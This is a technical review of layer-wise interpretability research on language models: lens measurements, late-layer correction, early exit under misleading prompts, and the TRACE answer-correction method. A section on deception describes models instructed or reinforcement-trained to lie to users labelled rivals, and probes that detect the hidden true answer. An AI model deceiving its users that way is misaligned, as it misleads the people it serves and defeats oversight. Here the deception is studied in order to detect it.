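To rule out errors of the logit lens, Gao repeated the measurement with a tuned lens and found that 85.7% of questions were late, almost the same share as before. But the two lenses gave the same emergence point for only 74.9% of questions. Since any question that is late under both lenses counts as a match, at least 11% of questions were late only under the logit lens, and about as many were late only under the tuned lens.

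The questions that aren't late also have different average emergence points, about layer 23 under the logit lens, going by Gao's overall means, and about layer 8 under the tuned lens. At that depth a tuned lens often returns common words, so some of these early appearances are probably answers that begin with a word like "The". A tuned lens would also miss a right answer that the final output never contains.

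The second check removed the final normalization, and the emergence points stayed exactly the same. This is probably a result of arithmetic, though Gao takes it as strong evidence that crystallization is intrinsic to the residual stream. The only non-linear step in a normalization layer is division by a single number, as *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* explains, and later weight matrices can absorb the rest. TransformerLens, the library that MechLens builds on, does this by default, according to its documentation in *Further comments*. Removing the normalization then only multiplies every token's score by the same factor, which can't change any token's rank.

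One result doesn't fit this explanation. When Gao scaled the normalization up by half, the late share rose to 95.7%. A uniform rescaling couldn't cause that increase, so this setting must have changed something else.

### Does the late share predict which correction works?

Gao also concludes that DoLa, which contrasts the last layer's predictions with an early layer's, should work best on models with a late share above about 80%. Below that, Gao recommends activation steering, which changes the model's internal states directly. The version tested averages the difference between a model's states on truthful and untruthful prompts, then adds this average at ten layers while the model answers.

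| Model | Late share | MC1, no correction | MC1, DoLa | MC1, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 71% | 19.0 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% | 20.4 | 22.8 | 27.1 |

The proposed threshold depends on Qwen, the only one of the three models where DoLa beat steering. It did so by 18 questions out of 817, a difference Gao acknowledges isn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). The relationship across the three models also isn't monotonic, although Gao describes it that way. Llama has a much higher late share than Mistral, so DoLa should compare better with steering on Llama, but it compares worse.

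Steering may also have had an unfair advantage. Gao computed the steering directions from 256 "training pairs" from TruthfulQA and tested on all 817 questions. Lin and colleagues published the benchmark only as a test set, for models that have seen none of its examples, so the training pairs probably overlap with the test questions. The steering scores are also the best across 18 settings.

In a pilot on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the late share fell to 37.3%, and both DoLa and steering lowered MC1. DoLa's 5.6-point gain on the base model is evidence that late-layer amplification can help there, but much weaker evidence for Gao's explanation of why, particularly because DoLa almost always chose layer 0 or 1 for its contrast, regardless of where the answer emerged.

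### Answers the output matrix can't read yet

An answer can be present in the residual stream before the logit lens shows it. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked for answers without using the vocabulary. Rana asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions that share a limited set of answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, Rana averaged the states of all the questions to which the model gave the same answer, then tested whether a new question's state was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give.

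In every model, the success rate jumped at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. For Qwen2.5-7B, the jump came at layer 20 of 28, whereas Gao's pilot on the same instruction-tuned model found an average emergence point at 91% of its depth. Rana then removed from the states every direction that the output matrix uses to score the answers' names. The success rate in late layers barely changed, so the logit lens misses much of the information that identifies an answer.

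Rana also tested whether these states affect the output. For questions that a model got wrong, Rana shifted the state by the difference between the average state for the right answer and the average state for the answer the model gave. When applied 90% of the way through the layers, this shift made the model give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. When applied before the jump, it worked in at most 1% of cases.

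These averages show where the model's answer becomes fixed, at 47% to 71% of depth, whether or not that answer is true. It was wrong for about 30% to 50% of the questions. In the three larger models, more than half of the wrong answers were near misses, meaning the model could pick the right answer from a list of four. In these cases the right answer was typically the closest or second-closest at the jump and still ranked high in the final output, so the late layers neither moved it to the top nor pushed it far down.

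### A wrong preference that later layers reverse

The best evidence for late correction comes from Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*. Deng wrote 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer, such as a negation. At each layer, the logit lens gives the lead of one candidate answer over the other in each prompt, and Deng subtracts one lead from the other:

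$$\text{DiD}(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell)$$

In an invented example, a model completes "The lamp is on, so the room is" and "The lamp is not on, so the room is" with either "bright" or "dark". At the last layer, "bright" leads by 2 in the first prompt and trails by 3 in the second, so the difference is 5 and both answers are right. At a middle layer, "bright" leads by 1 in the first prompt and by 1.5 in the second. It may lead in both because lamps and brightness go together. Subtracting the second lead from the first cancels that effect and leaves −0.5, which means that adding "not" made "bright" more likely relative to "dark".

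Deng calls such a reversal a wrong-dip and measures its greatest depth between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. In a dip, the decisive word shifts the model's preference in the wrong direction, and later layers reverse the shift. The wrong answer doesn't always rank first during a dip. In the example, the middle layer still has the right answer to the first prompt.

The evidence so far comes only from a lens, with all the problems that lenses have. Deng therefore took the state from a middle layer, transplanted it into a neutral prompt, and let the model continue. In all twelve Qwen2.5 models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the transplanted states pushed the model towards the wrong word. The study covers 17 models in all, including some from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 series.

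A transplant is better evidence than a lens reading because the model's own later layers interpret the state, so a wrong preference counts only if it affects the output. For Llama, the raw lens showed an average dip of 0.72, while the transplants showed 0.023, about a thirtieth of that. If Deng had relied on the lens, Llama would have seemed to have a large wrong preference that its states hardly carry.

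Transplants are also limited because the later layers can't attend to the original text from the neutral prompt, so the experiment can't show how they would have used it. Deng's damage tests address this by keeping the original prompt and weakening the layers that supposedly make the correction.

### What happens when the late layers are damaged

If late layers correct some answers, damaging those layers should mostly affect the pairs with large dips. Deng measured the dips on intact models, then replaced weight matrices in the late layers with simpler approximations. The models' answers were 3 to 7 times more likely to change on pairs with large dips than on pairs with small ones. Compressing the middle layers in the same way did not produce this pattern, and neither did quantization, which stores all the weights at lower precision.

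Deng also silenced the last 15% of layers completely. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. As the theory predicts, the changed answers were concentrated in the pairs with the largest dips. Answers changed for 11% of pairs in the third with the largest dips and for none in the third with the smallest. In a second set of pairs, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. For Llama-3-8B, they were 6.7% and 0%.

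The quantization results are evidence against the idea that large dips simply mark difficult questions, which would fail under any damage. Failures under quantization had almost no connection to the dip, and the size of the final lead predicted them better. The effect of rewording the prompts also had little connection to the dip. But the pattern is less specific to late layers than the first test suggests. Removing half of the feed-forward channels in the middle layers also did the most damage to pairs with large dips, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

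Model families differ in how much they depend on late correction. On the transplant measure, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters had dips 0.14 to 0.18 larger than those of their base versions. The instruction-tuned version's dip was 0.06 larger for Mistral-7B and 0.03 smaller for Llama-3-8B. All of these models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so the difference was not visible in their outputs.

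Training can reduce a model's dependence on its last layers. When Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on right answers alone, the model became perfectly accurate on new test items, but its dip grew from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers gave the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043. Evidently, a model can reach the right answer without relying on a late correction.

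For pairs like these, the assumption behind late-layer amplification is the better one. In the lamp example, returning to the middle layer would make one of the two right answers wrong. Layer 0 would do no better, because both prompts end in "is" and so have identical scores there.

The finding doesn't carry over easily to hallucination, though. Deng's prompts state the facts needed for the answer, so the models didn't have to recall anything. And because at least 97% of final answers were right, almost every reversal the study could observe was towards the truth. The study therefore can't show how often late layers turn a right preference into a wrong one.

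"Late" also means something different in Deng's study than in Gao's. The last layer whose lens reading differed from the final answer was, on average, about 34% of the way through the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 55% to 59% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Most reversals ended well before the last few layers, at roughly the depths where Rana found that answers become identifiable.

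### What the second half of the network does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied more generally how the roles of layers differ. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on a small sample of arithmetic word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how this changed the output and the other layers' contributions.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what the following layers did, whereas skipping one in the second half hardly affected later layers, although it mattered about as much for the current token's prediction. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few special layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems to make many separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities rather than build new results on earlier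 ones.

Other measurements show the same boundary. In most of the first half, layers tend to erase what the residual stream already contains, while in the second half they mostly strengthen it. Logit lens predictions also start to match the model's final prediction around the middle layers. The last few layers are again an exception, because their contributions become larger.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar change from erasing to strengthening in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It mostly occurred at 55% to 75% of depth and did not shift on harder problems. But in the 7-billion-parameter models, the logit lens's top five tokens did not overlap with the final top five by more than 30% until layer 24, 25 or 26 of 28. Even ordinary predictions become readable very late in this family, which is another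 reason not to treat Gao's 85.9% as a finding about factual knowledge.

Correction also happens in earlier layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The researchers interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

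Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly layers affect the prediction, and strengthening a false answer would look the same as strengthening a true one. Their finding that the second half of a model strengthens existing features is therefore compatible with late-layer amplification, but it does not show that the later layers favor true answers. The finding could also support using earlier layers, because if the later layers mostly refine, the information needed for the answer should already be present around the middle, and an early exit from there might lose little.

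They don't support returning to layer 0. When Csordás and colleagues replaced a prompt token's state with an uninformative average at any layer up to about the middle of the network, the prediction got worse. In those layers, the model is still gathering information from the question.

### Wrong answers arrive late too

Da Silva and colleagues had already found that true and false answers begin to rise at the same layer. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, looked for the same pattern with tuned lenses on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They tracked the probability of each model's final choice, which rose abruptly at the same layers whether the choice was right or wrong, but ended somewhat lower for wrong choices.

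Wrong choices tended to settle slightly later, so a late change was, if anything, a weak sign of an error. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive for nearly every combination of model and dataset, but usually below 0.3. The tuned lens's bias towards the final output may make the trajectories of right and wrong choices look more alike than they are.

Mathematics provides a clearer case. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) examined solutions whose only error was a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse. Across five models and two types of problem, 70% to 100% of the wrong signs had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network. Correct signs reached their largest lead equally late, except when Gemma computed determinants.

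Some of the layers responsible fit the name late-layer amplification. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 of 80 increases the lead of whichever sign the model is about to write, right or wrong. In Qwen2.5-72B, two late layers always push towards a minus, and a layer between them pushes back when the model writes a plus. Qwen2.5-72B makes errors when nothing opposes the push towards a minus.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted the direction that represents "minus" at the late layers. On Llama's integration problems, this reversed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs, but also all 24 correct ones. They found no component in that direction that distinguishes a correct minus from a wrong one, so amplifying or suppressing the direction can't select for the correct sign.

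When a model has to choose between two conflicting answers, its choice also becomes visible late, whichever answer is true. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models read statements that contradicted what they had memorized. In every model family tested, the memorized answer and the one in the text separated decisively under the logit lens only in the second half of the network.

Right and wrong answers can still differ in how the model reaches them. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) predicts errors from eleven numbers describing the geometry of each trajectory through the layers, and reports better predictions than the model's own confidence gives in nearly all configurations. In errors on HaluSum, a summarization benchmark, the model typically committed too early, in the first half of the network, and then an unusually large late contribution disrupted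 the state. In errors on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the state instead drifted off course in the middle layers. Undoing the late change might help with the HaluSum errors, but the model had often committed too early before that change.

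## When does an earlier layer give a better answer than the last?

The clearest cases come from prompts that contain mistakes. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave language models a series of worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new text to classify. They labelled every example correctly in some prompts and consistently swapped the labels in others, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. A model that copies the swapped pattern gives the wrong label even if it has processed the new text correctly.

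They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with tasks including judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. With 40 examples in the prompt, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J classified 65.5% of new texts correctly when the labels were right and 37.4% when they were swapped. On tasks with more than two labels, its errors tended to follow the swap. It chose the exact label the swap would assign about twice as often with 40 examples as with none.

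Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's labels were right or swapped. At what they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with right labels but started to fall with swapped ones, a late decline they call "overthinking". In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B.

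The next experiment removed the late layers altogether, keeping the first 16 layers of GPT-J, the first 30 of GPT2-XL and the first 32 of GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in percent, adjusted for each model's general tendency to favour particular labels.

| Model | Swapped labels, all layers | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Right labels, all layers | Right labels, late layers removed |
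|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

GPT-J gained about 10 points on the misleading prompts and lost 1.5 on the good ones. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so GPT-J's loss and GPT-NeoX's gain may both be noise. Results from Llama-2-7B give some further support, since its layer-19 answers were more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets with swapped labels.

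Even for GPT-J, early exit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to swapped labels, reducing the loss from 28 points to 16. Layer 16 is just past the critical layer, so some of the copying had already happened.

### The attention heads that copy

Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier positions in different patterns. When Halawi and colleagues removed only the late attention heads from GPT-J, accuracy on swapped labels rose to 47.6%, almost the same as when they removed the late layers entirely. Removing only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0%. The harm in GPT-J therefore comes from late attention heads drawing on the mislabeled examples.

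The search for the heads responsible used a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. When the model has to classify "beet", some heads attend to the label "sport", which the prompt has wrongly assigned to earlier vegetables. The five heads that showed this pattern most strongly raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's. Random sets of five heads showed almost no difference.

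Removing those five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between good and misleading prompts by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Removing random heads barely helped. This is strong causal evidence, particularly because Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using a different task from the ones they tested. When only half the labels were wrong, the average reduction was only 15%.

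The last layer may not be making a mistake here. Forty examples that consistently call good reviews "negative" could be a request to use the word that way, and a model that follows them is doing what makes worked examples useful. Accuracy is measured here against the ordinary meaning of the labels. Random or half-wrong labels give the model no consistent rule to follow, so its final answer is harder to defend. Early exit helped with those prompts too, although they lowered GPT-J's accuracy only about half as much as fully swapped labels did.

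Early exit also helps only when the labels have a meaning outside the prompt. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" and swapped those, early exit did no better than chance. The better answer at layer 16 apparently comes from the normal meaning of words like "positive", which the model learned in training. The late layers override that meaning with the one in the prompt.

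### Early exit as a safeguard

A fixed cut-off layer is awkward because nobody knows in advance whether a prompt is misleading. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) replicates the late decline on newer models and introduces a method that chooses the exit layer separately for each question. The model answers at the first layer where its most probable answer reaches a confidence threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the method discards the examples or documents in the prompt and uses the full model's answer to the question alone.

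To set $\lambda$, Wynn and colleagues compare the two ways of answering on a set of questions with known answers:

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context and early exit}) - \ell(\text{full model's answer without context})$$

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average of $\ell_c$ is how much the context raises the error rate. The user picks a tolerance $\epsilon$, say 0.05, and a statistical test selects a threshold that keeps the average below $\epsilon$ with high probability.

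Earlier methods of this kind set negative losses to zero, so they ignored every case where the context helped. Suppose that at some threshold the context spoils 6 answers in 100 and corrects 8 others. The error rate falls by 2 points, but a method that ignores the corrections measures an increase of 6 points and rejects the threshold. Wynn and colleagues keep the negative values and rescale the losses from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, as the test requires. With a tolerance of 0.05, their method used on average 53% fewer layers than the older approach on eight classification tasks and kept the average loss within the tolerance.

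The guarantee applies only to the average across all contexts. In the invented example, if half of the 100 contexts were misleading and all 6 spoiled answers came from that half, the error rate on misleading contexts would rise by 12 points, but the average would still be within the limit. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything for harmful contexts alone. For some tasks, no threshold keeps the benefit of good examples while preventing the harm from bad ones.

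They also tested the method on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For some of these questions, the passage contains only a plausible wrong answer. The method discarded the passage for 3.0% of these misleading questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones. When it did so for a misleading question, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time. Discarding the passage therefore improved the answers to only about 2% of the misleading questions.

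This fallback is itself a last-layer answer. If someone knows the context is bad, deleting it protects the model without changing how its layers are used. Early exit is more useful when the quality of the context is unknown.

Wynn and colleagues had to forbid exits in the first half of the network. Early layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so a rule based on confidence would have triggered an exit there. In their 32-layer models, the earliest permitted exit was layer 16.

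### Counting letters

Like a misleading prompt, a strong default answer could push a model away from the right one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most scored close to 33%, the level of random guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama gave all three answers about equally often.

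The models' internal states contained much more information about letter counts than their answers did. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, then tested it on words it hadn't seen. At the word's last token, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, even when the model's own answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the count, their accuracy stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B.

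They then used the logit lens to find where the wrong count becomes more probable than the right one. They measured the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right count. On about 100 prompts that the models got wrong, a few components at the very end of the models increased this gap. The table gives the average increase in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
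|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward network, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that late components then suppress it. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the models' states contain enough information to derive the count. Each classifier handles only one letter, so it can succeed if the state contains the word's spelling, even if the model has never worked out the count.

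The gap can also grow without any suppression. Suppose the right count is 2, and in the last layer the probability of "1" rises from 0.04 to 0.60 and that of "2" from 0.02 to 0.30. The gap grows from 2 to 30 points, although the right count has become 15 times as probable and the ratio between the two hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues say its final layer raises the default answer by about 30 points. If that figure is accurate, the right count must also have gained about 13 points, because the gap grew by only 17.

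The analysis also used only prompts that the model got wrong. A component that pushes Qwen towards "1" will look harmful on words where the count is 2 or 3, but the same push produces the right answer when the count is 1. Similarly, the late layers that push Qwen2.5-72B towards a minus sign help or hurt depending on the problem. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether removing the late components makes the models count better, so the study suggests that late components push the models towards a default answer but doesn't show that an earlier layer has a better one.

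A late component can lower the probability of right answers while making the top answer right more often. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured how the last feed-forward network in GPT-2 Small changes the model's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text. He grouped the words by how many of seven particular neurons were active, which roughly tracks how predictable the word is. With none active, the network raised the right word's probability by 19 points on average. With five or more active, as for 89% of the words, it lowered that probability slightly. But when all seven were active, it moved the right word into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times.

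### Is the truth lost, or only unexpressed?

If the last layers still contain the truth, there are ways to recover it without going back to an earlier layer. Instructions to lie are a convenient test because the researchers know what the model would otherwise have answered. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true, and told them to be honest, told them to be deceptive, or gave them neither instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the deceptive instruction cut accuracy on basic affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Other models complied less, and Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

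Long and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict the answer the instruction called for. The probes did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that the lie comes from a late change in which word the model selects.

Their results fit the opposite view at least as well. When the instruction is to deceive, a probe that predicts the instructed answer is predicting the lie, so the lie may already be represented by the middle layers. We can't tell whether the probe is reading the lie or the truth, because each is always the opposite of the other and can be predicted from it. Long and colleagues also found that the internal states for honest and deceptive instructions diverged most sharply at layers 10 to 16 of Llama, well before the last layer. They acknowledge that they ran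 no causal test.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the correct bit and rivals the opposite one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time, then tested two probes on its final layer.

The first probe learned only from conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUC for the true bit was 0.006, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Reversing its output would give 0.994, so the final-layer states still carried information about the true bit. The true bit and the required answer are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so training on allies alone can't determine which one the probe learns. A second probe, trained on both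 kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same final-layer states.

In the models where the first probe failed at the last layer, it had read the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that middle-layer probes usually report the model's knowledge. The second probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer, so the earlier layers' apparent advantage came from how the first probe was trained. A researcher with only the first probe would conclude that the truth is present in the middle layers and gone by the last.

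However, the second probe had about twice as much training data and needed labelled examples of lying, which someone monitoring a real model may not have. The probe may also just be detecting a copy of the bit, because the prompt states it. So Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000 by about layer 24. But that model lied to rivals only part of the time, so the strongest result still comes from the simpler game.

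The recovered signal also had little influence on the answers. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's state along the direction the second probe had learned, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested. In a Qwen2.5-14B model, a much larger push made 57% of the answers truthful when the true bit was 1, but the push was the same on every trial and might simply have favoured one answer. Evidently, a probe can read truth at the last layer even when it is hard to use that signal to make the model answer truthfully.

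Compliance with a falsehood can also be determined before the last few layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines routine task requests that contain a false claim, which models often fulfil without correcting it. When the model failed to correct the claim, early-layer attention to it was only about 0.6 times as strong as in the successful cases. In layers 19 to 27 it was 2 to 2.3 times as strong, but the middle layers had already determined that the model would comply. Taking the answer from a middle layer probably wouldn't help here, since the extra attention to the false claim comes later.

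### Picking a layer or averaging them all

Any method that goes back to an earlier layer must decide which one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, give a reason to doubt that a single choice can work well. They trained probes on the attention heads of every layer to predict whether a statement is false, then compared the best single layer with a plain average of all the layers' scores:

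$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l$$

Here $L_l$ is the score from layer $l$ and $m$ is the number of layers. In all 18 combinations of six models and three sets of statements, the average beat the layer that looked best on the training data, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUC points (on a scale of 0 to 100).

The best layer varied even within one model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was usually layer 28 on one dataset, 21 on another and 13 on the third. For Qwen2.5-7B on the third dataset, it was different in each of five splits of the data. Guo and colleagues compared parts of the network in nine combinations. Averaging over the full depth beat averaging over either half in all nine, and the better half depended on the model.

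Learning a separate weight for each layer made little difference. The results were never more than 0.72 points from those of a plain average, which was very slightly better overall. With only a sixteenth of the training data, the learned weights did worse in every combination, by up to 9.2 points. Guo and colleagues explain that the differences between layers mostly repeat information already in the average, so weighting them gains little and risks fitting a lot of noise.

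Neither the early nor the late layers were reliably best, which counts against both assumptions in their simple forms. But averaging across layers would also help if every layer carried the same signal with different noise, so the result doesn't show that each depth contributes something unique. The result is also about detecting errors, not correcting them. On TruthfulQA, Guo and colleagues used the method to predict whether the model's own answer would contain an error, and it reached an AUC of 71 to 81.

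### The conditions, and how far back to go

The experiments that changed the output, by Halawi and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues, both used misleading context. Letter counting, where the model has a strong default answer, may be another case in which an earlier layer does better. But in Deng's negation pairs, the prompt stated the facts correctly and the late layers corrected errors. One possible explanation for both patterns is that late layers often make the answer agree with the prompt, whether or not the prompt is correct.

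The implications are less clear for ordinary factual questions, where the prompt contains neither the answer nor a misleading example. The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA may act as default answers, like Qwen's "1", and an earlier layer could then do better on those questions. However, neither early-exit study tested TruthfulQA, and Kim and colleagues found that right and wrong choices rise at about the same layers, which gives no particular reason to expect an earlier layer to do better.

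When an earlier layer does give a better answer, it is somewhere in the middle of the model. Halawi and colleagues kept 57% to 73% of the layers in the three models in their table, and Wynn and colleagues kept at least half. At these depths the model has already combined the question with whatever it learned in training, but in much earlier layers it has not yet done so. In Jayabahu's comparison task, for example, even a trained probe found no information about the inferred bit in the first 16 layers.

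Layer 0, the state TRACE returns to, would fail on these tasks. For example, Wynn and colleagues' prompts for classifying news articles all end with "Topic:", so layer 0 would give every article the same topic.

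## How does one system, TRACE, use both assumptions?

TRACE chooses among supplied candidate answers, so it can correct multiple-choice answers but can't write its own. Ranade, an independent researcher, argues that no fixed depth is always the most reliable, so TRACE picks its correction according to the question and the model. It needs no training, labelled examples or outside documents. But it must apply the output matrix to many layers, which makes scoring take 2.27 times as long on average, a much greater slowdown than DoLa's.

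TRACE starts with the candidate trajectory, whose last row, $b$, holds the final scores that an uncorrected model would use. It first checks whether the differences between candidates follow one pattern across the layers or several. If they follow one, a number computed from the model's weights, I(M), determines which correction applies.

| Question | Model | When TRACE corrects | Scores that replace $b$ |
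|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-directional | Any | The final layer is unsure, an earlier one has a much clearer lead, and the most decisive layer has a different favourite | Those of the most decisive layer |
| One-directional | I(M) above 1 | A summary of several layers, $t$, has a clearer lead than $b$ | $t$ or $2b - t$ |
| One-directional | I(M) of 1 or less | The best final score is below −1 | Those of layer 0 |

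In all other cases TRACE keeps the final answer.

### Effective dimension

To sort the questions, TRACE uses the second half of the network, except the very end (layers 16 to 30 in a 32-layer model). At each of these layers, it subtracts the candidates' average score from each candidate's score, because only the differences between candidates affect their ranking. At layer 20 of the bridge example, "in 1931" scored −2.40 and "in 1937" scored −2.30. The average is −2.35, so the centred scores are −0.05 and 0.05.

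With two candidates, the centred scores are always equal and opposite, so every layer's pair is a multiple of (1, −1). Only the size of the lead and which candidate holds it can change between layers. With three candidates, one layer's centred scores need not be a multiple of another's. For example, they might be (1, 0, −1) at one layer and (1, −2, 1) at another.

The effective dimension turns this into a number. If $X$ is the matrix of centred scores, with one column per layer, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, then

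$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much the scores vary along one direction. In the three-candidate example, the two layers are at right angles, so the eigenvalues are their squared lengths, 2 and 6, and the effective dimension is 64/40 = 1.6. With two candidates, only one eigenvalue is non-zero, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the effective dimension is always 1. Statisticians call this formula the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as "softer" than the rank of a matrix, because a weak direction counts as a fraction of a dimension rather than a whole one.

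TRACE treats a question as one-directional if its effective dimension is at most 1.0015. This limit is very strict, because a question becomes multi-directional once about 0.08% of the squared variation lies outside the main direction. For example, if the centred scores are (1, 0, −1) at one layer and only (0.05, −0.10, 0.05) at another, the effective dimension is 1.015, which exceeds 1 by ten times the allowed amount.

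Nearly every question with three or more candidates will exceed that. On average, only 5.26% of TruthfulQA's questions (43 of 817) are one-directional, and the overall share is the same for all 15 models that Ranade tested. The 43 are probably the questions with just two candidates, so the effective dimension seems to do little more than separate these from the rest. Every HaluEval question has two candidates, so I(M) affects the HaluEval results and almost none of the TruthfulQA results.

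Ranade justifies the split with a theorem. According to part of it, any weighted combination of $b$ and $t$ with a positive total weight gives the same ranking as $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda t$ for some number $\lambda$. This is correct, but the proof does not depend on the assumption that the question is one-directional, so the result holds for all questions.

The other part gives a case with three candidates in which no such combination can rank the third one first. If $b = (3, 2, 1)$ and $t = (2, 3, 1)$, the combined scores are $(3-\lambda,\ 2+\lambda,\ 1)$. The third candidate would win only if $\lambda$ were both above 2 and below −1. If a different layer ranks that candidate first, mixing $b$ and $t$ can't recover that layer's answer. The theorem gives a reason to have another operator for such questions, but as Ranade acknowledges, it doesn't show that TRACE's operator is the right one.

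### The most decisive layer

For multi-directional questions, TRACE looks for the layer with the clearest preference. It applies softmax to the candidates' scores at each layer and computes the entropy $H_\ell$, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. It then divides the lead of the top candidate over the runner-up, $m_\ell$, by this entropy plus a small constant:

$$D_\ell = \frac{m_\ell}{H_\ell + 0.1}$$

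The layer with the highest $D_\ell$ supplies the new ranking if three conditions hold: its top-ranked option differs from the final layer's, some layer in the second half has a lead more than 2.7 times the final layer's, and the final layer's entropy is above 70% of its maximum.

In Ranade's example from Qwen3-14B, the false answer "21 years old" takes the lead only at the final layer, and the most decisive layer is layer 31. All three conditions hold, so TRACE returns the true answer, and the lead grows from 0.42 to 10.56.

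This operator is a form of early exit in which the layer varies by question. Ranade allows any layer from layer 1 up, whereas Wynn and colleagues had to rule out the first half of the network because early layers were often confidently wrong. On a TruthfulQA question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, the final layers of all 15 models rank a stereotype above the true answer, that zodiac signs are not correlated with personality. TRACE corrects 12 of the models, using layers as early as layer 3 (in LLaMA-13B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-1B) and as late as layer 31.

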